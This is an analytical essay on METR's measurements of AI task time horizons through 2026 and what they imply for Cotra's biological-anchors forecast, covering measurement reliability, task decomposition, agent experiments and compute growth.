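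The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

### From minutes to a working week

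METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), puts the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. The time horizons of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster from 2024. The tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

METR (2026) revised the measurements in January, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The estimated long-run doubling time stayed at about seven months, but the estimate fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. Much of this drop came from the choice of tasks, since early versions of GPT-4 did worse on the new set and recent models did better.

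The table gives the January estimates and a later one for Claude Opus 4.6 from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In March, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, so the older values may have changed slightly.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
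| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information in putting the horizons of GPT-6 Astra and other recent models at about a working week, still doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

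### How reliable the long horizons are

The longest estimates depend on few tasks, and people had completed only five of the 31 long tasks in the January set under timed conditions. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, so these tasks could do little to distinguish it from a stronger model. Cotra therefore doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

The human times are also uncertain. The reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between people would make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the people who tried and failed would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

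Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a more flexible curve to the same 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The recent growth was all in the harder range, so it is more impressive than the multiples suggest.

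Models appear to perform worse on real work than on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal tasks. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had guessed in the spring that the gap for internal tasks was a factor of two or three. These estimates aren't directly comparable, since Greenblatt was discussing 50% success and Naam uses extrapolations instead of METR's own measurements. But METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests.

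### What week-long ability implies about the effective horizon

A time horizon describes the finished model, while Cotra's multiplier concerns the compute needed to train it. A developer could therefore, in principle, get a week-long time horizon by training on samples that each last a second, or on samples that each last a year.

For a model with 100 billion parameters, Cotra's formula with K = 1,700 and α = 0.8 gives about 10^12 training samples. If each sample had to be as long as a 40-hour task, the samples would contain nearly 5 × 10^17 tokens, about 14,000 times the 36 trillion on which Alibaba trained Qwen3. Frontier developers don't publish their totals, but it is very unlikely that any of them has trained a model on that many tokens.

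We can also work backward from the token count to the horizon length. Thirty-six trillion tokens is about 10^13 subjective seconds, or roughly ten seconds for each of the 10^12 samples. Doubling the tokens to allow for a large amount of reinforcement learning raises this to about 20 seconds. A larger model would need more samples, so each would be shorter. If the formula's constants are roughly right, the effective horizon for learning to do week-long software tasks is therefore closer to seconds than to a week.

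This is good evidence against setting the effective horizon equal to the length of the task. It has at least two possible explanations, with different consequences for the genome anchor. Skills learned from short samples may transfer to long tasks, in which case they might transfer to even longer ones. Or the software tasks may have a short effective horizon, because a programmer who runs the code finds out within minutes whether the last change worked. In that case, success on week-long software tasks is weak evidence about work whose results take years to appear. Both explanations are probably partly true.

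The speed of the growth is less informative about whether training compute must rise in direct proportion to the horizon. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold a year. Effective compute, which adjusts the amount of computation for better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year according to the Epoch AI figures that Astral Codex Ten reproduces. Even under strict proportionality, that growth would be enough to train for horizons ten times longer each year, provided developers used none of it for larger models. The evidence against strict proportionality is how little training developers needed to reach a horizon of a week.

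The growth might also slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January revision, predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The November doubling time of 3.6 months is a little longer than January's 89 days, but METR had changed the tasks, so it is too early to call this a slowdown.

### Whether the choice of horizon moves the forecast

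In the retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people across most work) probably won't require horizons of years, because most human projects take less than a year or consist of parts that do. As an informal check, he asks whether the average employee of an AI laboratory stays for more than a year. If not, successive employees who each work for less than a year can do valuable research.

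He also relays the AI Futures Project's guess that AI could begin serious self-improvement with a horizon of a few weeks to a few months. Replacing the genome anchor's horizon of five and a half years with one month would lower its median estimate from 3 × 10^33 FLOP to about 5 × 10^31.

The argument about employees is reasonable, but it concerns the length of tasks, not the length of training samples. It also assumes that each new employee can spend the first months learning how the laboratory works, which is the ability Cotra wanted long samples for.

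Alexander is less convincing when he treats the short-horizon hypothesis as ruled out because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds. Cotra's hypothesis was that a brain-sized model trained on samples of that length would be transformative, and its median estimate of training compute is around 10^31 FLOP. Success at short tasks with less compute doesn't contradict the hypothesis, and neither does the absence of AGI so far.

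His larger claim is that the choice of horizon hardly affects the forecast. He writes that the extremes roughly cancel, so keeping only the hypothesis with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same result as averaging them all. That may well be true, but it only means that Cotra's middle estimate is close to the average. Someone who became confident in the shortest or longest horizon would get a very different date.

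Cotra's medians for the neural network hypotheses run from 10^31 FLOP with a short horizon to 10^38 with a long one. Alexander describes the whole distance to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude, and the horizon alone can change seven of them. How much time that represents depends on the growth of effective compute:

| Growth in effective compute | Time to cross seven orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
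| 3.6-fold a year, as Cotra expected | 12.6 years |
| 10.7-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates | 6.8 years |

A seven-year difference is large when the recalculated forecast that Alexander discusses puts AGI in 2030. The real difference could be larger, since spending can't grow at this pace forever.

He is right that Cotra's error about growth shifted her published date more than the horizon did. Over ten years, the difference between the two growth rates compounds to a factor of about 50,000, which is still less than the factor of ten million between the shortest and longest horizons. The horizon had little effect on the median because Cotra had spread her probability over the whole range, so evidence that ruled out one end of the range would change the median.

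### Short training as the cause of failure on long tasks

AI Futures Project uses Cotra's concept of horizon length to explain why AI had trouble with long tasks. People don't have horizons in the same way. A poor programmer writes bad programs of any length, while the models of early 2025 could write good short programs but lost track of longer ones. Giving a person more time usually improved the result, but the scores of AI agents levelled off. When Claude played Pokémon, it spent hours wandering through areas that a person could finish in minutes.

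The mix of training explains this. As a rough illustration, AI Futures Project suggests that 90% of training might be next-token prediction, 9% simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% everything else. People grow up doing a much wider range of tasks, from taking a step to keeping up a friendship. Evolution also prepared them for long pursuits, and they learn from few examples. A developer can't make up for this with quantity, because playing a billion ten-hour video games would take ten billion hours.

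Some of the later evidence supports this account. Horizons began to grow faster around 2024, when developers started rewarding models for completing whole tasks, and METR considered that a likely cause. But if the main problem was a shortage of long training, surprisingly little of it was enough to fix the problem. Most training samples are still one token long, yet the tasks that models can complete have grown from minutes to a working week.

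AI Futures Project calculated that if horizons kept doubling every seven months, they would reach a day in 2028 and a week in 2030. Its chart used 80% success, so November's result isn't directly comparable. If the ratio between the two measures were the same as for GPT-5, a 40-hour horizon at 50% success would be about seven hours at 80%, which is nearly a working day and more than a year ahead of that projection.

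AI Futures Project expected growth to speed up. It reasoned that people complete long projects by dividing them into goals, keeping notes, and learning what they need along the way, and that an AI with those general skills could use them on projects of almost any length. Going from one year to a hundred thousand years might therefore be easier than going from one second to one day. If so, the effective horizon for learning to manage a five-year project could be much shorter than five years, because the same skills are useful in a week-long project.

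### Tasks that are easy to check

Greenblatt thinks models' time horizons differ greatly between kinds of software work, which a single figure doesn't show. At the start of March 2026, he estimated that public models had a 50% horizon of between one month and several years on tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. This was about 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, while he had expected it to be four times. He thought their 90% horizon was much shorter.

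Greenblatt based this partly on his own experiments, in which he gave AI agents two software projects that he thought would each take 3 to 30 person-years, along with an hour or two of written guidance. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project, their program came close to or beat a large commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs and missing features. The code was poor, and the agents tended to stop before trying the more difficult improvements.

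For the horizon question, the method matters more than the totals. An agent writes a set of tests, then repeatedly changes the program and runs them. When a bad decision causes a test to fail, the agent can correct the decision, so it can keep making progress for as long as someone pays for the computation. The plateau that AI Futures Project had described a year earlier largely disappears under these conditions.

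According to Redwood Research, easy checking helps because developers can use the checks as rewards in training and the agent can use them while it works. Greenblatt suspects that the agent's use of them helps more. Tasks that a developer can score but the agent can't check seem closer in difficulty to tasks that nobody can easily check.

An obvious objection is that if a test gives a result within minutes, a project like this is a long series of short tasks, and finishing it is no evidence that a model can handle a year's delay in feedback. Greenblatt accepts much of this. He notes that the approach works less well for software with many interacting parts or difficult algorithms, where the programmer has to understand the whole design before changing a piece. On a machine learning research problem, which depended more on good ideas, his agents made between a few days' and a little over a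 week's progress.

The reply is correct about the evidence, but it also weakens the case for long samples. If developers can turn a year of valuable work into thousands of short steps with quick checks, they don't need to train a model on year-long samples to automate that work. Cotra listed this possibility in 2020 as one way to shorten the horizon. How much of the economy's work can be divided like this remains uncertain.

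Greenblatt also writes that developers generally can't run reinforcement learning on tasks that use as many resources as the largest real projects, but that transfer from smaller tasks might not be that hard. A short effective horizon requires a similar assumption. His main doubt is about judgment, such as knowing which of several reasonable approaches is worth pursuing. He thinks judgment improves more slowly than other abilities, and mostly through pretraining or practice in the same field.

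### Long projects as many short tasks

Cotra, who now works at METR, came to a similar view about long software projects. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below roughly 40. By March she thought it would exceed 100 hours on tasks like METR's, if anyone could still measure it. If the longest horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to nearly 100 by the end of December, so her March estimate still looks reasonable.

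Her more important argument is that tasks become easier to divide as they get longer. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A browser game that takes a day can be split up, though awkwardly, since the graphics and the rules keep affecting each other. A month-long project benefits from a written plan and separate pieces, and nearly every project that takes years has both.

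Most large software projects might therefore be "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat", as Cotra puts it. One possible exception she gives is a mathematician who struggles with one hard conjecture for a year before a breakthrough.

In the strongest version of this argument, an AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some copies would manage and divide the work, others would carry out the pieces, and all would keep thorough records. If 80 hours were also the longest training sample a developer needed, the genome anchor's median would fall by a factor of about 600, to around 5 × 10^30 FLOP.

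Cotra doubts that this would fully work. People on a large project benefit from an unwritten understanding of the whole, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who lack it might take two months. But AI agents can keep far more detailed records than human teams do, because their labor is cheap and they don't tire of the work.

Her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, also describes a colleague's proposal to measure a task by how long it takes a large team instead of one person. The two times were nearly the same for METR's older tasks, which took at most about 20 hours, but would be very different for a project that 50 people could finish in a month. If team time is the better measure of difficulty, horizons measured in one person's working time should soon grow much faster, without the models getting any better at work that can't be divided.

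This supports Cotra's 2022 view that a model might automate most AI research without learning new skills very efficiently, because no single model would have to carry a long project from beginning to end. She doesn't present it as a new estimate of the multiplier. Cotra put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2026 at about 10%, because models were still worse than people at research judgment and creativity, but thought it much more likely within three to five years.

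### Slow feedback, learning on the job and small models

METR's tasks have clear results, so they exclude work in which nobody knows for months whether a decision was right. Its November update came a little closer to such work. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, as Newsroom America reports.

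These failures fit poor feedback better than a long horizon, because no program can reliably mark the answers during training, while a person can judge a philosophical argument in minutes. Cotra's definition counts sparse or biased feedback as a reason for a longer effective horizon, so the results are some evidence about her multiplier, but not about whether training needs samples that last years. Choosing a research direction would be a better test because the feedback is both slow and unclear.

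Models are also worse at ordinary office work than their time horizons suggest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

METR's measure also leaves out learning on the job. METR gives its human testers little background and compares them with new hires or freelancers who have never seen the project. An experienced employee would often be faster. Each model run is likewise a fresh attempt at a self-contained task, so the score doesn't depend on whether the model gets better at a job over several months. AI Futures Project explains that METR once chose one month as a threshold for economically transformative AI partly because new employees start to become useful after about that long. A model with a one-month horizon on self-contained tasks wouldn't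 necessarily be able to learn a job as a new employee does.

METR mostly tests frontier models, which are far larger than the genome anchor's 750 million parameters. The closest in size on its older chart is GPT-2, whose largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, but OpenAI released it in 2019, before developers began overtraining small models or rewarding them for completing long tasks. The rapid growth in task length since then is evidence that large models need long samples less than Cotra assumed. That growth may have depended on the models' size. Testing this would require measuring the time horizon of a model like Qwen3-0.6B after the same kind of task training.
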